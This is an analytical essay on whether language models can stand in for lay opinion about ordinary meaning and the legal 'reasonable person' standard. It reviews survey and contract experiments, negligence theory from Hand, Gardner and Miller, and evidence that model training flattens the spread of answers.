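Arbel and Hoffman could answer that a judge without a model has no poll either and must rely on one person's intuition. A single person is therefore a reasonable comparison for deciding whether a model would improve on what judges do now. But the original case for using models was that they draw on the writing of millions of people, which should bring them closer to the average than a single person is.

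### Simulating a whole survey

In *The Ordinary Meaning Bot* (2025), Johannes Kruse uses a model to simulate many respondents instead of asking it for one answer. He gives the simulated respondents demographic profiles and surveys them about ordinary meaning. According to Arbel and Hoffman, he accurately reproduced the answers of 2,835 human respondents.

This is a more demanding test than matching one person, because it compares the simulated survey with a real one. But Arbel and Hoffman do not say how large the remaining errors were, so Kruse's result is hard to compare with the 20 or so points in Choi's data. A simulated survey can also get the average right while understating how much people disagree. Jang and colleagues also found that pooling personas worked less well than asking GPT-4o to predict the distribution directly.

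Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes less favorable results. Inspired by Newsom's opinions, a researcher named Chen ran a series of experiments to test whether popular models could pass as an "ordinary reader." Chen concluded that the models are less consistent than many people assume and do not currently interpret texts as people do.

The most useful test of Kruse's method would be to simulate a survey on words that nobody has yet asked the public about, and publish the predictions before surveying people. Survey results in the model's training data could not explain a match.

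### Predicting a clause that the parties wrote

All these tests treat survey answers as the truth about ordinary meaning. Courts that interpret contracts usually want to know what the parties agreed to, which a survey of strangers cannot establish. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman therefore hid one clause of a real contract, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers to choose the outcome from four options. They could then mark the answers right or wrong by checking them against the clause.

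In one contract, an agency booked a rapper for a European tour, and in the invented dispute he injures himself and cancels a show. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show did not take place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Across three such contracts, 465 lay respondents chose the right outcome 55% of the time and 48 lawyers and judges 59%, compared with 25% for guessing. Six models averaged 88% on these contracts and 87% on another 119, most of them filed in 2026.

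Much of this success depended on what contracts of each type usually say. The models were right 68% of the time when given only the contract's title and the dispute. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the three contracts to favor the other side, accuracy fell to 60%. Among the 119 contracts, the models were right about 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal default and about 60% when it departed from it. Accuracy on the clauses that departed from the default was still well above chance, so the models must also have used the rest of the contract.

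The experiment also shows why agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. In the third contract, a manufacturer had made bottles based on a tea company's forecast, and a follow-up question asked what price the manufacturer could charge for them. Models answered this question 84 times and were wrong every time, choosing the price stated elsewhere in the contract in 81 cases. People did much better. On the 119 contracts, all six models got the same five clauses wrong, and they all gave the same wrong answer on two of them. Arbel and Hoffman cite the models' convergence as a sign of reliability but accept that the models' errors are strongly correlated and that a panel of models does not provide independent verification.

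These findings are consistent with the results on the insurance disputes because the two tasks differ. Predicting what commercial parties put in a contract takes knowledge of how deals work, and models are trained on a great many contracts. A model that does this better than lawyers may still be wrong about how the public would understand a word, as in the example of paint in a bathtub.

### What people say about words and how they use them

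When Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping," he hoped to draw on all the sentences in which people had used the word. Purushothama and colleagues doubt that asking for a definition does this, because a model's training text also contains many sentences about words, in dictionaries, textbooks and online arguments over usage. A model can imitate those sentences without working out any pattern from how people use the word, and research they cite suggests that models are not good at that kind of analysis.

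The two kinds of evidence can conflict. Many people say that a tomato is a fruit, because they learned it at school, but look for tomatoes among the vegetables. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court held that an import duty on vegetables applied to tomatoes because people usually eat them with the main course and not as dessert, even though botanists classify them as fruit. A model that had learned mainly from what people say about tomatoes could get that case wrong even if its training text contained thousands of recipes that pointed to the right answer.

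Surveys only partly avoid this problem, since respondents also know they are being asked about words. But deciding whether a policy covers Belinda's walls is closer to using the words than defining "internal source" is. This is a reason to ask models about particular cases as well as definitions, though Newsom came to prefer the general question.

Researchers could also give a model the start of an ordinary sentence about a landscaper's working day and compare the probabilities it assigns to "trampoline," "hedge," and "patio" as the next word. If those probabilities matched people's judgments better than the model's direct answers did, the model would contain the knowledge Newsom wanted, but asking for a definition would be a poor way to get it. A low probability for "trampoline" would not show that the word "landscaping" excludes installing one, though, because people rarely mention trampolines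 in such sentences whether or not they would call that work landscaping.

The word "reasonable" could be tested in the same way. Someone who says a reasonable landlord gives 24 hours' notice may be repeating what leases say, and may still call a landlord who texts an hour before coming to fix a leak reasonable.

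## Legal theory: why the reasonable person is not simply the average person

Even if a model could report exactly what ordinary people do and what they consider reasonable, a court deciding a negligence case would still have to ask whether ordinary people are careful enough.

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges north from Virginia. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their crews missed the forecasts of a gale, and two barges sank off New Jersey. Other tugs on the route heard the forecasts and took shelter. Only one tug line routinely supplied its boats with radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand of the Second Circuit still held the two tugs responsible for the loss. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "strictly it is never its measure."

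Custom is still evidence of what is reasonable. The owner would have struggled to explain why these two tugs had no radio if almost every tug had carried one, while if almost none did, radios might have been too expensive or unreliable. But a receiver was cheap, and a forecast could save a barge. A model that accurately described the habits of tug owners in 1928 would have given the court useful evidence but the wrong answer about whether the owner was negligent. Survey respondents also seem to treat custom only as evidence. In the negligence experiment that Arbel repeated, they often held a company negligent even though it had followed common practice.

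### A question for whoever decides the case

In *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person*, Gardner explains that common practice cannot be the measure because the reasonable person is the justified person, someone who acts, believes or fears for reasons that no other reasons defeat. This person need not be perfect, because a court tests one thing at a time. For example, someone who commits a crime under a threat of death may have a justified fear even if the crime itself was not justified.

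On this account, the reasonable person standard does not assume any particular theory of justification, so jurors can use it whether they weigh costs against benefits or think mainly about fairness. A judge who tells jurors to decide what a reasonable person would have done is telling them to use the standards they would use if that legal rule did not exist, which Gardner calls passing the buck.

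He finds a good reason for it in Aristotle. Any rule will cover some cases it should not and miss some it should. A rule that shops must inspect their floors every 20 minutes would be too strict for an empty bookshop and too lax for a crowded supermarket, and adding exceptions would only produce more rules with the same defect. Leaving the question to the jury avoids this, because its answer applies only to the case it has heard and does not bind the next jury.

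Gardner illustrates the difference between a reasonable person and an ordinary one with a juror in a rape trial, who must decide whether the defendant reasonably believed that the complainant consented. The juror considers whether the belief was justified if she asks what a reasonable person would have believed, but how common it is if she asks about an ordinary person, and a common belief may be unjustified. Gardner regards assessing justification as the reasonable person's basic role, though he admits that courts often blur this distinction.

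A model that predicts survey answers may still be useful to a juror who follows Gardner's approach. Jaeger's respondents gave their own verdicts on whether a company was negligent, so a prediction of their answers summarizes many people's views about what was justified. But the juror would still have to judge what was justified rather than simply adopt the majority view.

Gardner allows that custom can settle some questions, such as which side of a shared path cyclists use, where several rules would work equally well and what matters is that everyone follows the same one. Courts also hear expert evidence about the customs of trades and professions, although even a profession's approved practice can fall below the standard.

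He also recognizes a drawback. People who want to avoid liability have to guess how a stranger on a jury will judge them, or even how that stranger thinks an ordinary person would. Both guesses are about what people think, so an accurate language model could help a shopkeeper make them.

### What "ordinary care" adds

Zipursky (2015), in *Reasonableness in and out of negligence law*, thinks legal theorists confuse being vague with having no meaning. "Reasonable" is vague, but in negligence it refers to ordinary care, the care that a reasonably careful person would take. Jurors can apply this standard without first calculating which risks are worth running. Zipursky therefore rejects the Hand formula, which he thinks grossly misrepresents negligence and demands too much. He calls his alternative a conception of "moderation and mutuality."

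Gregory Keating, another tort scholar, shares most of Zipursky's views but not this one. In *Must the Hand Formula Not Be Named?* (2015), he replies that removing the formula would mean repudiating a century of tort law and theory. The experiments on lay judgment don't clearly support either position. In Jaeger's 2021 experiments, people's judgments never depended on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Their judgments did depend on this in most of the separate experiments he published in 2025, which gave no information about custom.

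If Zipursky is right, a model that has learned how people talk about being careful may already have learned a good deal about the standard. But ordinary care is not the same as average care. Most drivers occasionally glance at their phones, and a jury may still find that a driver who did so failed to take ordinary care.

Zipursky also notes that a rule against unreasonable conduct may allow more than a rule requiring reasonable conduct. The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, whereas negligence law requires reasonable care. This distinction makes the survey by Patel and colleagues harder to interpret, because they asked for the reasonable length of a traffic stop. Someone who answers 12 minutes may not think a 13-minute stop is unreasonable. To find the legal limit, researchers would have to ask when a stop becomes too long.

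### Whether a community has a single standard

Hand objected that common practice can be careless. Miller and Perry (2012) go further in *The Reasonable Person*, arguing that any definition of reasonableness based on what people actually do or believe is logically unacceptable. They accept only normative definitions, which say how people ought to behave. Jaeger quotes their conclusion that learning what the reasonable person is like from familiarity with society is "not merely difficult or impractical; it is impossible."

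Their argument uses social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's judgments into one. Miller (2013), in *Community Standards*, sets out the model for obscenity and notes that he and Perry had applied it to negligence. In a negligence version, each person divides all possible acts into acceptable and negligent ones. The only restriction is that neither a person nor the community may call every act negligent, since there must be some way to behave properly. Miller then requires any method of combining these judgments to satisfy four axioms:

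- Homogeneity: if everyone has the same standard, it is also the community's standard.
- Responsiveness: if everyone becomes more tolerant, or stays the same, the community's standard does not become stricter.
- Anonymity: everyone's opinion counts equally, so it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Neutrality: the method does not favor any act in advance.

Suppose Ann thinks a shop should guard against spills with hourly patrols, Ben with non-slip mats, and Cara with a clerk in every aisle. Each considers everything else negligent, including doing nothing. A majority vote would condemn every option, because at least two of the three reject each one. Under the restriction, the community has to accept at least one option.

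The community cannot accept doing nothing. If all three people had accepted only patrols, mats and clerks, homogeneity would have made those three options the community's standard. Their actual views are stricter, so by responsiveness the community cannot accept anything beyond those three. It must therefore accept at least one of them, say patrols. The three people's views differ only in which precaution each prefers, and anonymity and neutrality forbid favoring any person or precaution, so the community must accept mats and clerks too.

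Now suppose Ben and Cara come to accept several other precautions but still reject patrols. Responsiveness prevents the community from becoming stricter, so patrols remain acceptable even though only Ann approves of them. The general result has the same form. If Aᵢ is the set of acts that person i accepts, and each of n people accepts at least n acts, the community's standard has to be

A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

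Under this rule, an act is reasonable if at least one person accepts it, so it is negligent only if everybody thinks so. In a large and varied community, that would excuse almost anything. Miller notes in an earlier paper, *The "Reasonable Man" and other legal standards*, that such a rule would require a unanimous jury to find a defendant negligent. California lets nine of twelve jurors decide a civil case, so its courts already use a method that the axioms exclude.

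Neutrality is the easiest axiom to doubt. Miller defends it for obscenity because there is no objective way to compare works. But precautions often differ in measurable ways, such as their cost, the time they take or how many accidents they prevent. Miller (2025), in *The Limits of Tolerance*, shows that the problem is much less severe when the options lie along a line, as speeds do.

Suppose Ann accepts speeds from 45 to 70 miles per hour on a certain road, Ben accepts 50 to 55, and Cara accepts 60 to 65. A majority accepts 52 and 62 but rejects 57, so majority voting doesn't give a coherent standard. Miller's median rule takes the median of the three lower limits and the median of the three upper limits, giving a range of 50 to 65. Under his assumptions about what people want, nobody can gain by exaggerating their view, as they could if the rule used averages. So a community can have a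 coherent standard for many of the quantities that Patel and colleagues studied, such as hours of notice.

The axioms are about combining people's opinions of acts, so they do not apply in the same way to a count of what people do. Miller and Perry recognize the difference between common views and common practice. In *Good Faith Performance*, a later article on contract law, they argue that every definition of community standards is either theoretically unsound or impractical.

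The argument still allows courts to use a model as a source of information. If a model predicts that 70% of people would call a shop careless, the judge or jury can consider that figure and still decide otherwise. The axioms become relevant if courts adopt the majority's predicted answer as the standard for every case. Each verdict might look sensible even if the verdicts together left a shop with nothing it could do without being found careless. Miller points out in *The Limits of Tolerance* that nobody might notice, because a court sees only the case before it.

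### Fitting the standard to the defendant

An average also depends on the group being averaged, and courts do not always compare a defendant with the whole population. American courts usually compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. They compare a blind pedestrian with a reasonable blind person. Someone facing a sudden emergency they didn't cause need only do what a reasonable person would do with as little time to think.

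The adjustments have limits. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), the Minnesota Supreme Court held a 12-year-old driving a motorboat to the adult standard. English courts expect a learner to drive as well as a qualified driver. As in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, poor judgment is generally no excuse. Gardner explains that giving the reasonable person all of a defendant's traits can defeat the standard's purpose, because jurors may have to imagine an unreasonable reasonable person.

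In *The Reasonable Person*, Moran (2010) considers the standard useful because it blends individual and objective qualities. This blend also means that a survey alone cannot settle what is reasonable. A survey could show how carefully 12-year-olds usually drive motorboats, but not whether the people they might injure should have to accept that level of care.

Ordinary people make similar adjustments when they imagine a reasonable person. For *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg (2026) wrote 11 legal cases and listed 15 features of each defendant: five demographic traits, five dispositions and five actions. In one case, Nadia, a 34-year-old software engineer, shoots her husband while he is beating her. He has abused her before, and she did not seek help after an earlier visit to the emergency room.

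One group of 150 people rated how relevant each feature was to the outcome, how much control the defendant had over it and how normal it was. Four other groups of 50 people had different tasks. The first chose what a reasonable person in the defendant's situation would have in common with the defendant, and the second chose what would be different. The third chose what they would change to prevent the harm, and the fourth judged which traits the legal standard should take into account.

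People kept 59% of the features and changed 6%. Of the features they changed, 95% were actions. In Nadia's case, the main change was that a reasonable person would have sought help after the hospital visit. Each additional point of normality on the seven-point scale multiplied the odds of keeping a feature by 3.7, and each additional point of control multiplied the odds of changing one by 3.2.

These people started with someone much like the defendant and changed a few unusual things that the defendant could have done differently, rather than imagining an average member of the public. Their sense of what is normal still mattered a great deal, which fits Tobia's finding that people place the reasonable amount between the average and the ideal.

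They disagreed about which traits the law should consider. On a scale from 0 to 100, support averaged 68 for a generic reasonable person, 55 for standards that included a demographic trait and 52 for those that included a disposition. Many ratings of the more specific standards were near 0 or 100. A model that reported 55 would get the average right but wrongly suggest that people agreed on moderate support, when they were sharply divided.

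Wu and colleagues did not test any language models, but others could repeat the experiment with models. The results would also be relevant to persona prompts. A model told to answer as Nadia might reproduce her decision not to seek help, which is one of the things people change when they imagine a reasonable person in her place. To do as people do, the model would have to keep her history of abuse but change that decision.

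### Whose average

For most of its history, the reasonable person was explicitly a man. Roman lawyers measured care against the good father of a family, and English judges spoke of the reasonable man. Elizabeth Handsley, whom Gardner quotes, argues that changing "man" to "person" may only hide the male standard, since a judge may still picture a man. The judge would then treat women's habits as a departure from a norm set by men's.

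In a passage Gardner quotes from *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003), Moran describes a different problem. Courts have often excused boys who knowingly did dangerous things, on the ground that they reasonably gave in to temptation, but have routinely rejected the claims of girls at play, even when the girls' behavior seemed much less dangerous. The courts here refused girls an allowance they gave to boys, rather than holding girls to a boy's standard.

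Gardner replies to Handsley that the reasonable person contains no standard, male or otherwise, so the results are only as good as the judgment of whoever applies it. That explains how the bias gets in but does not make it less serious.

One response is to choose a narrower group. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a federal appeals court in California judged a sexual harassment claim from the perspective of a reasonable woman, because it thought a standard that ignored sex tended to favor men's views. This approach can help a court notice what it might otherwise miss, such as how threatening a coworker's letters would seem to the woman who received them. But someone must then decide which differences between people matter.

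A more representative model would help with Handsley's problem but not necessarily with Moran's. The models that Patel and colleagues tested gave answers slightly closer to those of men, white people, older people and graduates, and better sampling or training might correct this. But if most people excuse reckless boys more readily than reckless girls, a model that matches public opinion perfectly will do the same, which would be a reason not to follow it.

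### The case for asking people

The opposing argument is strongest for tests that depend on what people believe, which are the tests where Arbel would rely most on models. A judge who finds an advertisement clear may know more than the consumers it misleads, so a good survey addresses the legal question more directly than the judge's intuition does.

Jaeger argues that even in negligence, the standard is and should be partly empirical, so that beliefs about how people actually behave inform the verdict. Jaeger's view is compatible with *The T.J. Hooper*, because Hand also accepted custom as evidence. It conflicts with Miller and Perry only if common behavior or opinion defines what is reasonable.

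A judge who rejects public opinion in the name of reason may be following personal preferences. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment were apparently swayed by sympathy for the defendant, but their written reasons didn't mention it. An estimate of lay opinion would make it harder for a judge to present a personal view as everyone's. A judge who disagreed with the public would have to explain why, though the estimate would not show which of them was right.

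In *The Reasonableness Machine* (2021), Brian Sheppard warns that people who want to automate the standard will be tempted by readings that are easy to compute, such as treating the reasonable person as the average person, even though few lawyers accept that reading. He expects better technology to make more widely accepted readings feasible. But if machines replaced jurors, citizens would lose a chance to deliberate and take part in government, however good the technology became.

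Language models have already weakened the technical obstacle, since they can give a verdict on a story without anyone first reducing reasonableness to a formula. But it is still tempting to treat the reasonable person as the average person, because researchers can check a predicted average against a survey and have no similar way to check whether a precaution was justified.

### What an estimate of lay opinion would settle

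Legal tests that use the word "reasonable" or refer to ordinary people differ in how much they depend on what people think. Descriptive tests depend mainly on what people believe or understand, normative tests on what is justified, and mixed tests on both. The table starts with the tests for which an accurate estimate of lay opinion would settle the most.

| Legal question | Type | What the estimate would settle |
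|---|---|---|
| Would this advertisement mislead a reasonable consumer? | Descriptive | Nearly everything, except how many misled consumers are enough |
| What do these words in a consumer contract ordinarily mean? | Descriptive | Most of the question, unless the parties meant something else |
| Would this statement damage someone's reputation? | Mixed | How people would react, but not whether a court should respect a prejudiced reaction |
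| Did the shop take reasonable care? | Mixed | What people expect and which dangers they know about, but not whether the usual care was enough |
| Was this search or detention unreasonable? | Mainly normative | Little, because constitutional rights also protect people whom the majority would not |

Medical negligence is hard to place in this order. The question is partly descriptive, because it depends heavily on professional practice, but that means the practice of doctors. An accurate estimate of what the public thinks would do little to show whether a doctor was negligent.

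A single test can also combine different types. American jurors deciding whether a work is obscene apply their community's standards to judge whether it appeals to a "prurient interest" in sex and whether it is patently offensive. They must also decide whether it has serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that this last question depends on whether a reasonable person would find such value in the work, not on whether an ordinary member of the community would. A poll showing that most people in a town saw no value in a novel would therefore not settle whether the novel had any.

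## Whether learning from text flattens judgments that should vary with the case

Courts leave reasonable care to judgment so that the answer can change with the circumstances. A common worry is that language models, which learn from many texts, average them into one middling answer. Averaging could hide people's disagreement about a single case, or it could erase the differences between cases, and only the second would turn the standard into a rule.

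### Lost disagreement and lost context

Suppose three people say how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering to fix a burst pipe, and three say how many before a routine inspection. The table compares their invented answers with those of three imaginary models.

| | Burst pipe | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 4 and 7 hours (average 4) | 24, 48 and 60 hours (average 44) |
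| Model A | Always 24 | Always 24 |
| Model B | Always 4 | Always 44 |
| Model C | 1, 4, 7, 24, 48 or 60 at random | 1, 4, 7, 24, 48 or 60 at random |

Model A answers 24 hours in both cases, which is the average of all six human answers. Both answers are wrong, because 24 hours is far too long to wait with water running and too short for an inspection. Model B gives the average human answer in each case, so its answers vary with the context and leave out only the disagreement among people.

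A standard identity separates the two losses. If variance is the average squared distance from the mean, then

variance of all answers = average variance within a case + variance of the case averages

The people's answers have an overall spread of 515, with 115 from disagreement and 400 from context. Model A has no spread from either source, and Model B has 400 from context alone. Model C has 515 from disagreement alone, so its overall spread matches the people's even though its answers don't depend on the pipe at all. A test that pools the answers to both questions would rate Model C best, although Model B is a much better guide to how much notice to give.

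### How each loss could arise

Text prediction, the first stage of training, can preserve disagreement. A model is penalized least when its probabilities match how often each continuation appears in the text. If 60% of the relevant passages continue with "24 hours" and 40% with "48 hours," an ideal predictor gives those answers 60% and 40% of the time. Rare answers can still disappear when the model generates text, because a common setting discards the least likely tokens before the software picks one.

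A model trained to predict text can miss context that the texts leave out. It can learn how a burst pipe changes the notice a landlord must give before entering only from passages that connect the two. If most passages repeat a figure without the facts, the model may give that figure whatever the facts are. This could happen with the 24 hours in California's statute, although the same statute lets a landlord enter without notice in an emergency. A model that had memorized both provisions would treat a burst pipe and an inspection differently without exercising any judgment. It would go wrong in a case the statute doesn't single out, such as a tenant recovering from surgery.

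Later training narrows the answers further. Suppose 60% of raters prefer 24 hours and 40% prefer 48. A model that always answers 24 pleases a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time. One that gives each answer as often as raters prefer it pleases a randomly chosen rater only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so training for approval favors repeating the majority's answer. This removes the raters' disagreement from the model's answers, but the answers may still vary with the circumstances, since raters may well prefer a different one for a burst pipe.

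Jang and colleagues measured the narrowing by asking models to choose options in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and comparing the results with those proportions. The open model OLMo-2 had an error of 0.24 after text prediction alone, where 0 is a perfect match. The error rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after a last stage of reinforcement learning. Training on examples therefore raised the error about as much as training on preferences did. Extra training alone did not explain the increase, because a Qwen model did no worse after trillions more tokens of ordinary text prediction. These comparisons used small models, and even the versions trained only on text prediction did not reliably match the stated proportions.

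One of their tests on GPT-4o shows one loss without the other. When they told the model to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the proportions, it switched to B. Like Model B in the table, it responded to the change in the question but gave the same answer every time within each version.

### A pull toward the ideal

Models' answers may also drift away from what usually happens. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's answer about a quantity combines a descriptive part, the usual amount, with a prescriptive part, an ideal. Their online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports that answers from 15 models about 500 concepts shifted systematically from the average toward the ideal. The shift grew with model size and with instruction and preference training. When GPT-4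 acted as a doctor, it recommended shorter-than-average recovery times more often than chance would predict, in line with its ideal recovery time, which was also shorter than average.

People also place the reasonable amount between the average and the ideal, as Tobia found, so this mixture is not in itself a departure from human judgment. It would flatten differences between cases only if the ideal stayed fixed while the facts changed. Suppose an answer lies a quarter of the way from the usual amount to a fixed ideal:

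answer = 0.75 × usual amount + 0.25 × ideal

Two cases whose usual amounts are 40 hours apart would then get answers 30 hours apart, as long as the ideal is the same for both. If the ideal also changed with the facts, the gap could stay at 40 hours or grow.

The 2025 summary does not report whether the ideals change with the facts. An earlier version of the work gives some reason to suspect that they don't. Sivaprasad and colleagues found there that GPT-4's ideal was exactly zero for 19 of 36 everyday quantities, while people's average ideal was zero for only one. For example, GPT-4 put the ideal share of high school students who drink underage at zero, while people put it at about 14%. But the questions described no particular circumstances, and zero is a sensible answer if one takes "ideal" literally.

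### How alike the answers are

The best-known evidence of homogeneity comes from creative and other open-ended tasks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity. Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same sentence when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

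Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will look alike by that standard. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of pairs above 0.8, using a setting meant to increase variety. So the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

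Neither study has a human baseline. In the new responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but did not use them because they suspected that a chatbot had written most of them.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to seven models from different developers and, as a baseline, to 102 people. One test asks for unusual uses of objects such as a fork or a pair of pants. The average distance between two sets of answers, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity, was 0.738 for people and 0.459 for models. Shared habits of phrasing do not fully explain the gap, because it remained when they compared only one-word answers (0.850 for people, 0.708 for models). When they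 demanded bold ideas in the prompt and promised the model $200 for the top score, the models' distance on the full answers rose only to 0.576.

They also compared five models from Meta's Llama family with the unrelated models. The average distances were 0.441 and 0.445, an insignificant difference, so consulting models from several companies may add little variety. With so few models, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. A user who sees only one answer would not notice the lack of variety. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) describes a paradox in which models' answers look creative individually but are less diverse as a group.

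All these studies repeat a fixed request, so they measure whether models' answers to the same question vary less than people's, not whether models' judgments change with the facts of a case. The size of the difference may also not be the same in law, because people who know they are taking a creativity test try to be unusual, while someone asked what notice is reasonable has no such incentive. In the survey by Patel and colleagues, models' answers usually varied less than people's but varied more on some questions.

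### Closing a question that should stay open

Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider a uniform answer harmful because it ends a discussion. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the people who would otherwise argue about it. They include vague terms, which have one meaning but no clear boundary. "Reasonable notice" is vague in this sense.

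They argue that leaving some terms open is valuable because it makes people compare interpretations and consider the drawbacks of each. They cite the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's example of streets with few signs or markings, where uncertainty can make drivers slow down and watch one another. A chatbot's polished answer can lead people to stop comparing interpretations. Because asking a chatbot is so easy, the same interpretation can spread to many decisions, become the default and displace the alternatives. In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue rather than having people review each book.

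The argument predicts a loop in tenancies. A landlord and a tenant who might have agreed on two hours for a leak both ask a chatbot, and both get the answer 24 hours. If enough people do this, 24 hours becomes the custom for leaks, and courts accept custom as evidence of what is reasonable. Later models then learn from the resulting leases and disputes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues support their general argument with examples rather than measurements, so how often such a loop occurs is unknown.

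Courts close questions too, but a jury's verdict, as Gardner points out, does not bind the next jury. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also accept that a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. How far the model closes a question depends on how it answers. "About four hours for a burst pipe and two days for an inspection, though people disagree" leaves more room for judgment than "24." Patel and colleagues asked only for a number, so their results cannot show how the models would have answered in an ordinary conversation. Bard's answer to Judge Newsom's trampoline question, for example, was that it was a matter of opinion.

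### Whether answers still move with the facts

The claim that models ignore circumstances is based largely on questions that mention hardly any. On six of the 25 questions in the survey by Patel and colleagues, the middle half of the models' answers were all the same number. One of these asked how many hours a 12-year-old can be left home alone, and another how long a traffic stop should take. People's answers varied more on most of the six, but on two, at least half of the people also gave the same number. Each question described a single case, and everyone answered the same version, so the answers can't show whether models miss differences between cases.

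The human answers to such questions are also hard to interpret. One person may picture a mature child who lives next door to a grandparent, and another an anxious child on a remote farm. If so, some of their apparent disagreement comes from the different situations they imagined, and they might give the same answer if they knew which child was meant. A model that always gives the same number could then be failing either to imagine different situations or to reflect different values, and the survey results can't show which.

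Experiments that change the facts of a case can show whether models lose context. Arbel's negligence experiment varied both custom and cost. If the effects of the two add up, the averages for the four versions have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for people and 5.3 for models with personas. The models therefore exaggerated the differences between cases. But in his consent experiment, the models' consent ratings changed less than people's.

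In the mock trial by Sun and colleagues, which varied four facts at once, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates of guilt had a standard deviation of only 2.7 points across all versions. A fact with two equally common values that shifts the average by d points adds d² ÷ 4 to the variance, so no such fact can have shifted Claude's average by more than 2 × 2.7 = 5.4 points, not even the change from one accuser to five. The limit for o1 is about 24 points, so one model's estimates can barely change across versions of a case that change another's much more.

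A model is sometimes right to respond less to a fact, because the law requires courts to ignore some facts, such as the defendant's race. A model can respond to facts without good judgment, by following a rule that adds fixed points when a precaution is uncommon and when it is expensive. Arbel's stories also stated the important facts plainly, but in a real dispute someone has to notice that the aisle was dark or that the customer was carrying a child before deciding how much it matters. So his negligence results are good evidence against the claim that models always give one answer regardless of the facts, but weaker evidence that models can find the relevant facts in a long and untidy record.

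### Whether uniform answers are fairer

Someone who favors uniformity can reply that much human variation is arbitrary. The Texas bail decisions depended partly on which magistrate was on duty, and a model that gave everyone the same answer on the same facts would remove that source of variation.

This defense justifies giving one answer where people disagree, but not ignoring relevant differences between cases. Like cases should get like answers, and a burst pipe and an inspection are not alike. Both models in the notice example would treat all tenants with burst pipes equally, but Model A would also treat them like tenants awaiting an inspection.

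Even for lost disagreement, there is a price. Suppose 100 tenants bring similar disputes, and each decision has a 10% chance of being wrong. If 100 decision-makers err independently, about ten tenants get a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3

If one model gives the same answer to all of them, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 10% chance that everybody does. The expected number is still ten, but the standard deviation is

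100 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 30

Independent errors also produce conflicting decisions, which the losing side can cite on appeal, whereas a shared error looks like consensus. In Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiment, for example, the models answered one question wrongly all 84 times. However, a developer who discovers a shared error may be able to correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with 100 separate judges. Uniformity is therefore safest where someone regularly checks the answers against an independent source, such as a survey or a sample of cases decided by people.

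Disagreement is also useful information because it bears on whether a question should go to the jury. A model that could estimate disagreement could report it and still support consistent decisions.

### Restoring the spread

The simplest remedy, raising the temperature, works poorly. Temperature is a setting that makes less likely answers more probable by shrinking the gaps between the scores a model gives its options. In some tests by Jang and colleagues, the gap between GPT-4o's top two options exceeded 14, which corresponds to odds of about 1.2 million to one. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature of

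14 ÷ ln(70 ÷ 30) ≈ 16.5

and the interface allows at most 2.

Asking the model to describe the distribution of opinion in a single answer works better, as the survey comparisons showed. It was also more accurate than pooling personas on the 25 opinion questions where its descriptions were worst, with an average error of 0.34 compared with 0.49. But researchers can check the description only where a survey already exists, and it doesn't include individual answers. For researchers who need individual answers, Jang and colleagues vary the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, using 36 combinations. This reduced the error of pooled personas from 0.46 to 0.36.

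The method uses prompt sensitivity, usually a defect, as a source of variety. Two results suggest that, unlike Model C, it does more than add noise. Changing spaces and punctuation did not help, and the new method brought the gaps between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. Still, the extra answers come from rewording the question, not from different experiences of landlords or police.

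Other ways of adding variety are harder to interpret. Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that putting unrelated, randomly shuffled text in the prompt increased diversity more than personas or temperature did, though no model came close to human diversity. Such noise may match how much people disagree without matching who disagrees or why. Schaeffer and colleagues found that telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery made the most common idea less dominant but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

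Training on survey data could address the problem, but the result depends on which answers the model learns from. Training on the average or most common answer, as Harrington and Stillwell did, rewards the model for giving a single typical answer. Training on every respondent's answer would reward it for matching the share of respondents who gave each answer.

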